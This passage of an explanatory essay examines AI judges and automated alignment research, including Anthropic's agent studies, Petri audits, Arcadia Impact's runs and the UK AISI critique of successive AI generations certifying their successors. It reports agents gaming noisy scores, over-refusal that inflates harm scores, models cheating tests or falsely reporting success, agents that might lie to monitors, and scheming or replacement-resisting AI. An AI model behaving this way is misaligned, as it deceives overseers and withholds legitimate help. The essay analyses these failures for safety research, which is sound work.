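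Companies can make this check with their users. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025), the design company Canva describes testing its search engine on documents and queries generated by a language model. The search engine contained no language model, and Canva later ran experiments with real users, whose behaviour could contradict the synthetic results.

### Whether a system can contain human judgment

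Dietz's remedy also depends on the claim that human judgment "cannot be embedded as a reusable system component in the same way", which is too strong as it stands because developers routinely train models to imitate human ratings. The rerankers that Meng and colleagues tested were all trained on MS MARCO, a large search dataset with human labels. A developer can also pay people to rate thousands of results and tune an engine until those raters approve of its output. The engine will then satisfy new raters who share the first group's biases.

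Dietz counts hidden labels among the safeguards that a system can absorb, but it can do so only by predicting them. By that standard, it can also absorb human verdicts to the extent that it predicts them correctly.

A search engine can contain a model of people's past judgments, but not the verdict a human assessor has yet to give on a new result. If the judge is a public AI model, a developer can run it to get its verdicts in advance, even on a million drafts overnight. The companion article calls this difference "an operational fact about where the signal lives", not a claim that humans are special. If so, the advantage of using human assessors will shrink as models get better at predicting their verdicts. The low agreement on individual passages at TREC 2025 suggests that the advantage was still large then.

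An AI judge that nobody outside the competition could run would share some of this advantage. Clarke and Dietz also prefer human judges because search engines exist to be useful to people. That is a good reason to treat human verdicts as a better measure of usefulness, but an assessor is not the person who typed the query. For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", a NIST assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA marked the passage irrelevant, and Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with UMBRELA.

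Assessors also become less independent if they see the judge's grades first. In the same study, the average τ on single topics was 0.55 when assessors graded from scratch and 0.72 when they started from UMBRELA's grades. The two groups graded different topics, so the comparison is not exact, but it fits what Dietz, Zendel and colleagues call the rubber-stamp effect. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* suggests that people decide which facts an answer must contain before they see any model's suggestions, and that a model then do the tedious work of looking for those facts in each answer.

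## Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Engineers who tune a search engine to an AI judge still design the engine themselves. In two 2026 studies, researchers working with the AI company Anthropic had AI agents do the design work too, as part of research on making AI models behave as people intend (alignment research). The agents used hill-climbing, which means repeatedly changing a system and keeping the changes that raise a chosen score. Because agents can try far more ideas than a person can, they are more likely to find changes that raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure. How much the results prove therefore depends on where each score came from.

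### A weak teacher and hidden labels

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*) gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, a small version of the problem people will face if they have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are. A weak model labels training examples, with some mistakes, and the agents have to find a way to train a stronger model on those labels without teaching it the mistakes. The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong one was Qwen3-4B-Base. In the main task, the models had to pick the better of two chat answers.

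The researchers measured success by "performance gap recovered", or PGR. Suppose the weak teacher gets a share *w* of the test items right. The strong model gets a share *c* right after training on correct labels, and a share *s* after training with the method under test. Then

PGR = (*s* − *w*)/(*c* − *w*).

A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did no harm. Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. If the teacher were right 60 percent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 percent, the authors' score would correspond to a model that is right 64.6 percent of the time, and the agents' score to one that is right 79.4 percent of the time.

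The agents proposed the methods, wrote the code and trained the models, but they didn't grade the results. They sent their predictions to a remote server, which compared them with correct labels that the researchers had removed from the agents' workspaces. These labels did not depend on the agents, the weak teacher or the strong student, so if every Claude model had misjudged some kind of answer, the error would have lowered the score.

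An anchor can still become less reliable with repeated use. The agents could submit as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods rather than to check the final result. The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues had not predicted these, although Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries. On maths and coding, some methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on test questions that were harder or came from a different source, so testing on such questions would not have exposed them.

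Applying the methods to new tasks was a better check. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in maths. In coding it recovered 0.47, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best method recovered 0.75 in maths but made the strong model worse at coding. The test allowed changes to the settings for each new task but not to the method.

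Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had recovered 0.78 of the gap, so the trial did not test the method that reached 0.97. They suspect that they failed to elicit the larger model's knowledge, since they tried only one simple way of getting its preferences between answers. They also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

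Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, but that measure requires correct labels, which people supervising a smarter AI system would not have. Anthropic suggests that if agents found weak-to-strong methods that worked in many fields, developers could use those methods to train agents to evaluate research that is harder to check. The developers would then have tested the evaluators on questions with known answers but would be using them on questions whose answers are unknown.

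### Ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner turned to problems closer to the everyday work of AI companies. Their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covers ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page). For each failure, they picked a small open model, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters, that had plenty of room to improve.

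Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before getting any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected the method if it used benchmark data or text from a larger model. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result and posted it on a leaderboard. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours.

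The score came from three to five public benchmarks for each failure. For each benchmark, the program calculated the percentage by which the new model had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It then combined these percentages using a geometric mean, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and 1 percent on a third would score only about 20 percent, and one that made no progress on the third would score zero.

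Some of these benchmarks compare a model's answers with a fixed key, while others use a language model to grade them. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. They checked that the labels were right, that the benchmark differed from others for the same failure, and that a bad response showed the failure rather than a misunderstanding of the test. The benchmark also had to run quickly enough.

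This inspection would catch a badly broken benchmark, but it is too small to measure a modest error rate. Even if all 25 labels are right, as many as 11 percent of the rest could be wrong (at 95 percent confidence). The procedure was also slightly circular. Some benchmarks, such as HarmBench for jailbreaks, use a specially trained grading model. Where the full benchmark took too long to run, the researchers could substitute a stronger general model after verifying that it reproduced the original grading. This keeps the scores comparable, but the check misses any mistakes the two graders share.

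Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap, with the least progress on sycophancy and the most on reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a goal is stated). Each failure also had a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. These benchmarks varied in difficulty. The one for hallucination used a different dataset, while the one for power seeking used new games from the same collection. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

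Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. For each failure, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the participants submitted their ideas without seeing any scores, whereas the agents had roughly 150 scored attempts per failure and the researchers reported the best. The researchers therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison.

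The improvements came with lower instruction-following scores for all ten reported methods, and the drop was 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The program rejected a method if the trained model was clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions, but each test had only 200 to 300 questions, so the program could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

### Petri as a test

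The last check was Petri, an open-source tool that combines an automated auditor with an AI judge. The auditor receives a description of a failure, invents a scenario that might provoke it, and talks to the model under test for one or more turns. The judge then reads the conversation and rates the worst behavior from 1 to 10, with 10 being the worst. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. Models trained with the agents' methods scored better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

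The agents never saw a Petri score in this part of the study, and the researchers used the held-out benchmark, not Petri, to choose which methods to report. Sonnet 4.6 may well have misjudged some conversations, but nobody had rewarded the agents for finding its errors. The ban on text from larger models also guarded against preference leakage, since these small models came from other families and had not been trained on Claude's answers.

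Petri also gave results that the benchmark scores did not predict. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from different places on the leaderboard, with 100 conversations for each method.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Petri score for deception | Petri score for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
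| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all of the improvement on Petri came between the bottom and the middle of the leaderboard, and very little came between the middle and the top. For deception, the winning method did no better than a middling one. UMBRELA's grades had the same weakness when comparing the best search engines.

Chen and colleagues offer several explanations. The models may have learned all they could from the benchmarks, the small models may have reached their limit, or the gains may have continued too slowly to be visible with only four methods per failure. They also ran a search that accepted only unusual methods. For sycophancy, the best method from this search beat the best method from the ordinary search on the benchmarks but did worse on Petri, where it was barely better than the untrained model. If Petri's results were accurate, researchers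 relying on the benchmarks alone would have preferred the wrong method.

The researchers report too little evidence for that assumption. Their hand inspection covered the benchmarks, and in describing the Petri audits they report no comparison of Sonnet 4.6's ratings with human ones. A judge that is equally harsh on every model would still rank them correctly, so the comparisons between trained and untrained models are more trustworthy than the scores. But a judge could also respond to something the training changed, such as a more cautious tone, and that error would distort the comparisons too.

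### What agents do with a single benchmark

To find out why their methods carried over to new tests, Chen and colleagues ran a team of agents on prompt injection with only one benchmark to optimize against. The team's best method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks that the agents had not seen, it closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and made the model worse than the untrained one on the other (−11.9 percent).

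The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each team trying to raise its score on a different benchmark. On the three benchmarks, the typical agent closed 69.3, 24.2 and 79.2 percent of the gap. When the researchers ran each team's winner on held-out tests, the average change in score was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1.

This failure can happen even when a benchmark grades every item correctly. If the benchmark covers only a narrow part of the problem, the agents learn to solve that part. Using several benchmarks helps because a trick that works on one often fails on the others, so it adds almost nothing to the geometric mean. How much this helps depends on how different the benchmarks are. If they all came from the same template or used the same grader, the agents could exploit what they had in common.

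Some of the single-benchmark gains came from models that had learned to refuse more requests. A separate check required models to answer at least 58 percent of harmless requests, and the lowest-scoring model answered only 6 percent. On two of the three jailbreak benchmarks, the methods that failed this check closed more of the gap than those that passed: 80.1 percent against 28.6 percent on one, and 95.2 percent against 43.1 percent on the other.

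### Hill-climbing on Petri

In two larger experiments, the researchers used the Petri score as the measure to improve. Twelve Opus 4.8 agents spent a week training GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve did the same with Qwen2.5-72B. After each attempt, the model went through 548 adversarial conversations, and the judge rated it on ten dimensions, such as deception, self-harm and harassment. Petri required fewer resources than the benchmarks in these experiments because one set of conversations could cover all ten dimensions.

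The highest score in the 32B run was 48.02, but the researchers rejected that model because it refused too many harmless requests. The best model they accepted scored 21.61, and every model that scored between the two also refused too many. The rejected model did better than the accepted one on nine of the ten dimensions, often by a wide margin. For example, it closed 64.5 percent of the gap on sycophancy and delusion, while the accepted model closed 16.7 percent.

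Without that check, the researchers would have reported a result more than twice as good for a less useful model. The judge's ratings for harmful behavior may still have been accurate, since a model that refuses nearly everything does little harm. The researchers had added the check because they anticipated this problem.

However, the same judge also rated refusals, using the same conversations. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rejected model averaged 1.871 for excessive refusal and the accepted one 1.047. If most conversations got a 1 and clear cases of excessive refusal got a 9, about one in nine of the rejected model's conversations would have been a clear case. The accepted model only just passed, with the lower end of its confidence interval exactly on the limit. We should expect this when agents search for the highest score allowed, and it means that any leniency in the judge's refusal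 ratings would have raised the winning score.

In the 72B run, the four models with the highest scores, from 43.34 to 54.42, refused too much and had also become significantly worse at grade-school arithmetic. The best accepted model scored 38.66. Arithmetic problems have known answers, so the arithmetic check did not depend on the judge and would have caught the four models even if the judge had rated all their responses favorably.

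### Training Claude Opus 4.8 against Petri

The most ambitious run was closer to how Anthropic might one day use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix alignment failures in a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65 percent of the gap to a perfect Petri score. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72 percent.

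The table compares this run with the April study and the main part of the August study.

| | April | August, small models | August, early Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the changes | Nine Opus 4.6 agents | Five Opus 4.8 agents per failure | Sonnet 5 |
| Model they trained | Qwen3-4B-Base | Five small open models | Early Opus 4.8 |
| Score during the search | Hidden correct labels | Three to five public benchmarks | Petri |
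| Later checks | New tasks with correct labels | An unseen benchmark, larger models and Petri | The released model's Petri score |

With the small models, a good Petri score was evidence that a method worked beyond the benchmarks, because the agents had been optimising for something else. Here Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the Petri score itself, so the 65 percent figure mainly measures how well the search succeeded. It is like a student's score on a practice exam after more than 50 attempts. The auditor invents new scenarios each time, so the model could not have memorised them, but the scoring criteria stayed the same.

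Selection probably inflated the 65 percent as well. If 50 solutions are equally good and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 4.5 points too high on average. Auditing the winner again would remove this inflation, and the published scores for the two open models do come from repeat audits. But a repeat audit with the same judge would not reveal a bias in the judge, because the bias would raise the second score too.

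The released model presumably did not get its 72 percent this way, since nothing in the paper suggests that Anthropic selected it for its score on this audit. The true difference between the two models could therefore be larger than seven points. Anthropic says the winning solution, which used just over 2,000 training examples, is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. That comparison is fair only if the Petri score measures everything the production training achieved. Chen and colleagues warn that the finding covers ten failures, not alignment as a whole.

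This run also lacked a protection that the main study had. The main study's small models came from other companies, whereas Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and, if the researchers kept the same set-up, the auditor and judge were all versions of Claude. If Claude models tend to overlook some kind of bad behavior, the agent would be unlikely to correct it, the auditor might not look for it, and the judge might not mark it down. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the run could not have revealed it because its results consist of Petri scores.

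It is still reasonable to conclude that Sonnet 5 made the model behave better in conversations of this kind, at least according to the judge's scores. Many of Sonnet 5's attempts scored poorly, so a high score was not guaranteed, and the researchers rejected solutions that made the model refuse harmless requests or suspect more often that it was being tested. A stronger test would have used an auditor and judge from another company, or people reading a sample of the conversations, and withheld their verdicts from Sonnet 5 until the end. The public benchmarks might not have helped much, because capable models can already get nearly perfect scores on tests that are hard for small models.

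### Arcadia Impact's runs

When a score is noisy, agents can raise it without improving their methods. After each run in the main August study, a monitor running on Opus 4.8 searched the agents' transcripts for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and none of the 39 was a method the researchers reported. The monitor and the agents were the same model, so the monitor may have missed behavior that the model tends to treat as acceptable. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning.

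Luck mattered much more in a run that Arcadia Impact's alignment team describes in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*. The team asked Claude agents to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. There was no correct answer to compare the essay with, so an AI judge scored it. After about 150 submissions, the essay had barely changed. The agents had noted that the judge's scores were noisy and were resubmitting the same text to get a new high score. When the researchers asked them to do better research, they mostly kept following the original instruction to maximise the score. A second run with a different Claude model went much the same way.

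In Chen and colleagues' study, a lucky score could move a method up the leaderboard, but the method then had to do well on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The essay had no such second test. Its score depended on one judge's assessment, and the researchers found the problem by reading what the agents had written.

Agents' output becomes harder to read as they produce more of it. Each of Arcadia's runs produced a couple of hundred submissions full of jargon, and the team found that researchers often misjudged what had happened. One researcher thought a run had gone well, but on closer inspection one agent had been chasing noise, another had dropped its own work to copy a competitor, and a third had been optimising directly against the held-out score. Another researcher dismissed the second essay run entirely, although one agent had spent part of it collecting real data.

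The team's best tool for finding such episodes is to interrupt an agent, ask what it is trying to achieve, and have another model rate how well the agent's goal and behavior match what the researcher wanted. This adds another AI judge that relies partly on the agent's own account, and the team warns that the agent could lie. The tool has still been useful because it directs researchers to moments in the transcripts that they can read themselves.

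In Arcadia's most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately, which made the score useless. They then designed harder tests of their own and used them to improve their methods. The team repeated the run and saw much the same behavior. The team suggests that the agents did better work because they could no longer raise their score, but two runs of one task are weak evidence for this. When agents write their own tests, someone else also has to check that the tests are good.

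### The narrower title

In the original version of the August paper, Chen and colleagues considered this kind of research comparatively safe to automate because, in their study, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works." On harder problems, they wrote, flawed human judgment could let an automated researcher's errors go undetected, a danger that *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes.

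That was too strong. People had chosen the benchmarks and inspected only a small sample of each, language models graded some of them, and in the largest runs the score was an AI judge's opinion. A later version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), credits "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" instead. Its title drops the word "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. The abstract now describes the methods as "largely preserving" general capability, rather than "preserving" it, which better fits the drop in instruction-following.

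The researchers acknowledge other limits in both versions. They did not test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks, which commercial models normally undergo. They measured only a few abilities, so the methods may have damaged others. They also describe all their evaluations, including Petri, as proxies for how a model behaves in real use.

Agents can only optimise a score that already exists, and this is the limit that matters most for future systems. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for them, and some may appear only when an agent works for days on a single task. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict such failures and building tools that turn a few examples of a new failure into a test, but someone would still have to recognise the first examples as failures.

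## The plan for each AI generation to certify the next

In the most ambitious of Anthropic's runs, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on the alignment of a slightly more capable model. Some researchers hope to repeat that step with each new generation until the models are far more capable than any person. In May 2026, Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government, examined this plan in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. Their version draws on several earlier proposals and does not exactly match any of them.

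Many copies of one AI generation, Agent N, work with human researchers to align its successor, Agent N+1. The team then produces an overall safety assessment, which combines all the evidence into a probability that the new model is safe. If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, and it joins the team that assesses Agent N+2. People do a smaller share of the research with each generation. The hope is that if each generation is only a little more capable than the previous one, aligning it will take only research that the previous one can do.

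"Safe" means that the model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). The estimated risk must be low and statistically calibrated, so that it matches how often such models turn out to be scheming. Because Agent N+1 will also do research, the team must estimate whether people can judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. The plan could still fail with a model that has no hidden objective if nobody could tell its good research from its bad.

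### Errors without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues worry that the research will contain serious errors that nobody notices, and that the developers will confidently deploy a model that schemes. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. A scheming agent could sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next model, though in the second case the developers would at least know that they had failed.

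Their argument starts from the fact that developers cannot measure alignment directly, because they would have to put a powerful model where it could cause serious harm and see whether it did. Developers instead rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models deliberately given a flaw. Someone then has to decide how much these results reveal about the model the developers want to deploy.

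Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgment on such questions is systematically flawed. Some judgment calls are easy. Anyone can see that a photograph contains a bus, even if nobody can write down an exact rule for recognising one. Deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a strong one is much harder. Physicists in the nineteenth century widely believed in the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and the theory of relativity forced them to give it up. They could correct the mistake because it eventually led to predictions that failed. In alignment, developers might discover a mistake only after they have deployed a dangerous model.

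Training can make the agents' errors harder to find, because it rewards work that human reviewers approve. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors and reviewers catch 60 of them. If training eliminates those 60, the papers get better, but the reviewers will catch none of the 40 errors that remain. The number of errors falls in this example, but it could rise if agents also learn that confident conclusions win approval.

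The paper's evidence from current models is suggestive. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 percent of samples. People caught these cases, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still easy to catch. But they expect others to go unnoticed because a human researcher would not make them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could read the name.

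Finally, the pieces of evidence share assumptions. The agents have the same weights and training data, the reviewers have similar biases, and the studies use similar methods. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten assume that training selects one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate. If that theory is wrong, none of the ten is good evidence, even though each reports its experiment correctly.

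None of this requires an agent with bad intentions. Human researchers also make undetected errors and share assumptions, but a workforce of near-identical agents would share more of them and produce papers faster than people could read them carefully.

### Ten tests and one shared assumption

A small calculation shows how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose Agent N+1 has a 50 percent chance of being unsafe before testing, and it then passes ten tests. A safe model passes each test with probability 0.9 and an unsafe model with probability 0.45, so each pass is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the tests are independent, ten passes are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, and the probability that Agent N+1 is unsafe falls to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1 percent.

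Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that all ten tests rest on a false assumption, and that in this case unsafe models pass as often as safe ones. A safe model still passes all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, but an unsafe one now does so with probability 0.8 × 0.45¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰. Dividing everything by 0.9¹⁰, Bayes' rule gives

P(unsafe | ten passes) = (0.8/1024 + 0.2) / (1 + 0.8/1024 + 0.2) ≈ 0.167.

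The risk is about 17 percent, some 170 times the first estimate, although the test results are the same. Passing ninety more tests that rely on the same assumption would leave the risk at about 17 percent. Passing ten tests that rely on a different assumption, one that also had an independent 20 percent chance of being false, would cut it to just under 4 percent.

The ten passes also raise the probability that the assumption is false from 20 to about 33 percent, because an unbroken run of passes is more likely when every model tends to pass the tests. Roxanne's fuel gauge was the extreme case, since her method produced a match whatever happened.

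The calculation is easy given the 20 percent, but Bowkis and colleagues think people are bad at making judgments like that. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal how they depend on one another. For example, if we toss two fair coins and record the first result, the second result and whether they match, any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third. The dependence can also change. Before 2008, banks priced mortgage securities using correlations from years when house prices were rising. When prices fell, far more loans defaulted together than the banks' models allowed for. Similarly, if a new AI model learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

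A team could try to avoid the problem by basing its assessment on a few key papers, but if an agent chooses them, the team has to trust the agent's judgment about which papers matter.

### A chain that leads away from its reference

An inspector who doubts a grocer's test weight can send it to a more accurate laboratory. In the plan for AI, however, each system certifies a more capable one, so the chain of checks leads away from its reference. The plan works only if Agent 0 is sound, and approval from its successors could not establish that. Developers also could not use Agent 0 to check Agent 5 if Agent 0 could not follow Agent 5's research.

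Irving described this difficulty in a 2026 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. If developers already had a perfect superintelligent model, it could safely supervise the training of all its weaker predecessors. But they have to build the weaker models first, and Irving thinks nobody knows whether slightly weaker models can reliably guide stronger ones.

Scientists used worse thermometers to build better ones, but they had outside checks. A misaligned AI system might also stop people from replacing it, which a bad thermometer did not do.

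Errors also build up differently than in metrology, where each link adds an uncertainty of roughly known size. If each of five AI certifications had an independent 17 percent chance of being wrong, there would be a 60 percent chance that at least one was. A wrong certification, even if it was an honest mistake, could then put a scheming agent on the team that assesses the next model, creating the danger of sabotage that Bowkis and colleagues had set aside.

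### Carlsmith's case for automating experiments first

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). His target is an AI system that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. If people could build this system and have it do much of the remaining work, they would not need to align a superintelligence themselves.

Carlsmith thinks some kinds of alignment research are much easier to evaluate than others. Sometimes researchers only have to check whether a number improved. In fields such as biology and physics, they can test one another's ideas with experiments and mathematics, and they have a good record of recognising progress. Their record is much weaker in philosophy and long-range forecasting, where they can do little except think and argue. Much alignment research resembles biology, with the advantage that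 researchers can rerun a model as often as they like and look inside it. Carlsmith therefore expects developers to automate experimental work first. They could then use an enormous amount of this automated work to improve how they evaluate the rest.

Suppose an AI system can do research in string theory but has not seen the latest results. Physicists from other fields could try to obtain those results with its help, using some method for supervising work they don't fully understand. If they reached the answers that string theorists had already established, that would be evidence that the method works. Researchers could also train a model on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones that people can still grade, which would give some idea of how it might do on problems that nobody can grade.

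As with Anthropic's weak-to-strong methods, developers would still have to extrapolate from questions with known answers to questions without them. Irving distrusts this step partly because of Sparrow, a model DeepMind developed in about 2022. Sparrow was fairly good at avoiding racist statements when it answered factual questions, but after its developers also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote racist poems. This example shows that good behavior may not carry over to a new domain. It is little evidence about how a superhuman researcher would behave, because Sparrow was far weaker than today's models and anyone could see what was wrong with its poems.

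People can also evaluate work by considering who or what produced it. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect seems incapable of inventing such a story. Carlsmith points out that the same alibi would be much weaker evidence if it came from a superintelligence. A team that knows little about Agent N therefore can't evaluate its research just by reading it.

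Carlsmith recognises that his plan could become circular. If building the first trustworthy AI researcher required a lot of conceptual work that people could not do alone, they would need help from some other system, because the trustworthy one would not exist yet. He is cautiously optimistic that mostly experimental work will be enough. But he accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk, and that developers who get it badly wrong may not get a second chance. Bowkis and colleagues expect the worst errors to occur when the evidence is combined. Carlsmith's argument is therefore convincing about individual experiments but much less so about the overall safety assessment.

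He takes some comfort from commercial incentives, because companies will have to solve similar evaluation problems to automate other kinds of work. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* doubted that this would help enough. The commenter argued that companies can eventually measure an AI system's capabilities by the revenue it earns, but can judge its alignment only by human judgment, which may be wrong.

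### Where the two sides differ

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, made a case similar to Carlsmith's in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026. He argued that researchers need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves. They could read its work because it would be in their own field. They could also measure much of its progress, for instance with the "performance gap recovered" score or automated audits. If the model lacked good judgment about which ideas to pursue, it could try many and replicate the interesting results.

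Replication would catch lucky results, but copies of one model could repeat the same mistaken assumption. Automated audits have a similar weakness, since they rely on an AI judge. Leike also reported that his team had made little progress on difficult tasks that lack clear criteria for success, despite focusing on them for much of 2025.

Before the May paper appeared, Pfau, one of its four authors, replied to Leike. He argued that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, and that a field relying on one model or a few closely related models would lose that protection. He added that every stage of research involves judgment calls, down to which results to plot, so reviewers cannot check them separately. Leike agreed that correlated errors were a concern. He expected people to keep reviewing the important results for some time, which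 would let them notice such errors and change the agents' instructions. He also thought most of the small judgment calls would not matter much. Leike's answer is reasonable for errors that people can recognise, but it does not address Pfau's main worry, which was about errors they cannot recognise.

Human experiments that Irving described to 80,000 Hours suggest that being able to read an argument is not always enough to judge it. Researchers at OpenAI had pairs of people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. One winning strategy was to make a long, plausible argument with a flaw that neither debater could find. The honest debater might suspect a flaw but could not show the judge where it was. This happened among people of ordinary ability, and it is a problem for proposals to have AI systems debate each other while people judge.

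One reader of the May paper objected that it overestimated the danger of false confidence. The reader argued that people will know AI-written research contains hidden errors and give it less weight, so the main result will be slow progress. But caution helps only if people know roughly how cautious to be. In the example of the ten tests, a team that allowed for a 20 percent chance of a false assumption would calculate a risk of 17 percent and presumably refuse to deploy the model. A team that put the chance at 0.1 percent would calculate a risk of about 0.2 percent and might go ahead. A company in a hurry to release a model has a reason to choose the smaller number.

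Another reader, who works on verifying AI systems that operate in the physical world, replied that engineers can measure how thoroughly their tests cover the situations that matter. Such measurements would replace some broad judgments with specific checks, but the reader conceded that they would not help anyone combine correlated evidence.

Both sides want to automate alignment research, and they propose similar experiments. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ends, much like Carlsmith's string theory example. They also want to test whether agents can correctly combine forecasts of events that depend on one another. In addition, they suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies,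 and the studies would be scored on how well it did. People would have less to read, but if the original papers shared a false assumption, the new studies could score well by preserving it.

Carlsmith and Leike disagree with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how far human supervision can reach. Carlsmith and Leike consider the first AI system that matches human researchers, and people should mostly be able to follow that system's work. Bowkis and colleagues consider a series of systems that continues to superintelligence, with an overall safety assessment at every step. Carlsmith and Leike could be right about the first few steps without showing that the later ones will work. Even at the first step, someone has to estimate how likely it is that all the evidence shares a mistake, and neither side has a tested method for doing that.

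Irving and Pfau have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to automate alignment research itself. Its founders intend to alternate between mathematical theory and experiments, so that each can expose false progress in the other, and to have models from different families check one another's work. Theory and experiment are likely to go wrong in different ways, so combining them is a better safeguard than running more experiments of one kind. The founders admit that their proofs will cover only simplified cases, and they are "not confident that automation will work in time", even if no AI system is scheming. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant will fund work to make alignment more reliable or to find evidence of why it is hard.

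## Correcting an AI judge with human labels

People can read a random sample of what automated researchers produce, even if they can't read all of it. Statistical methods can combine a small set of human verdicts with a much larger set from an AI judge, and the result can be accurate even if the judge is not. The result stops being accurate when the sample people read no longer represents the answers the judge is scoring.

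### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Suppose a developer has a judge flag harmful answers from a model. The judge misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones, so the share it flags, *p*, usually differs from the true failure rate, *π*. If the judge's sensitivity is *Se* and its specificity is *Sp*, then

*p* = *π* *Se* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *Sp*).

In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who were studying screening tests for disease, published the correction that follows from this equation:

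true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, using human-labelled answers to estimate the judges' sensitivity and specificity.

Suppose 5 percent of the answers are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99. The judge flags 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 3.95 percent of the answers. The correction gives (0.0395 + 0.99 − 1)/0.59 = 0.05, the true rate.

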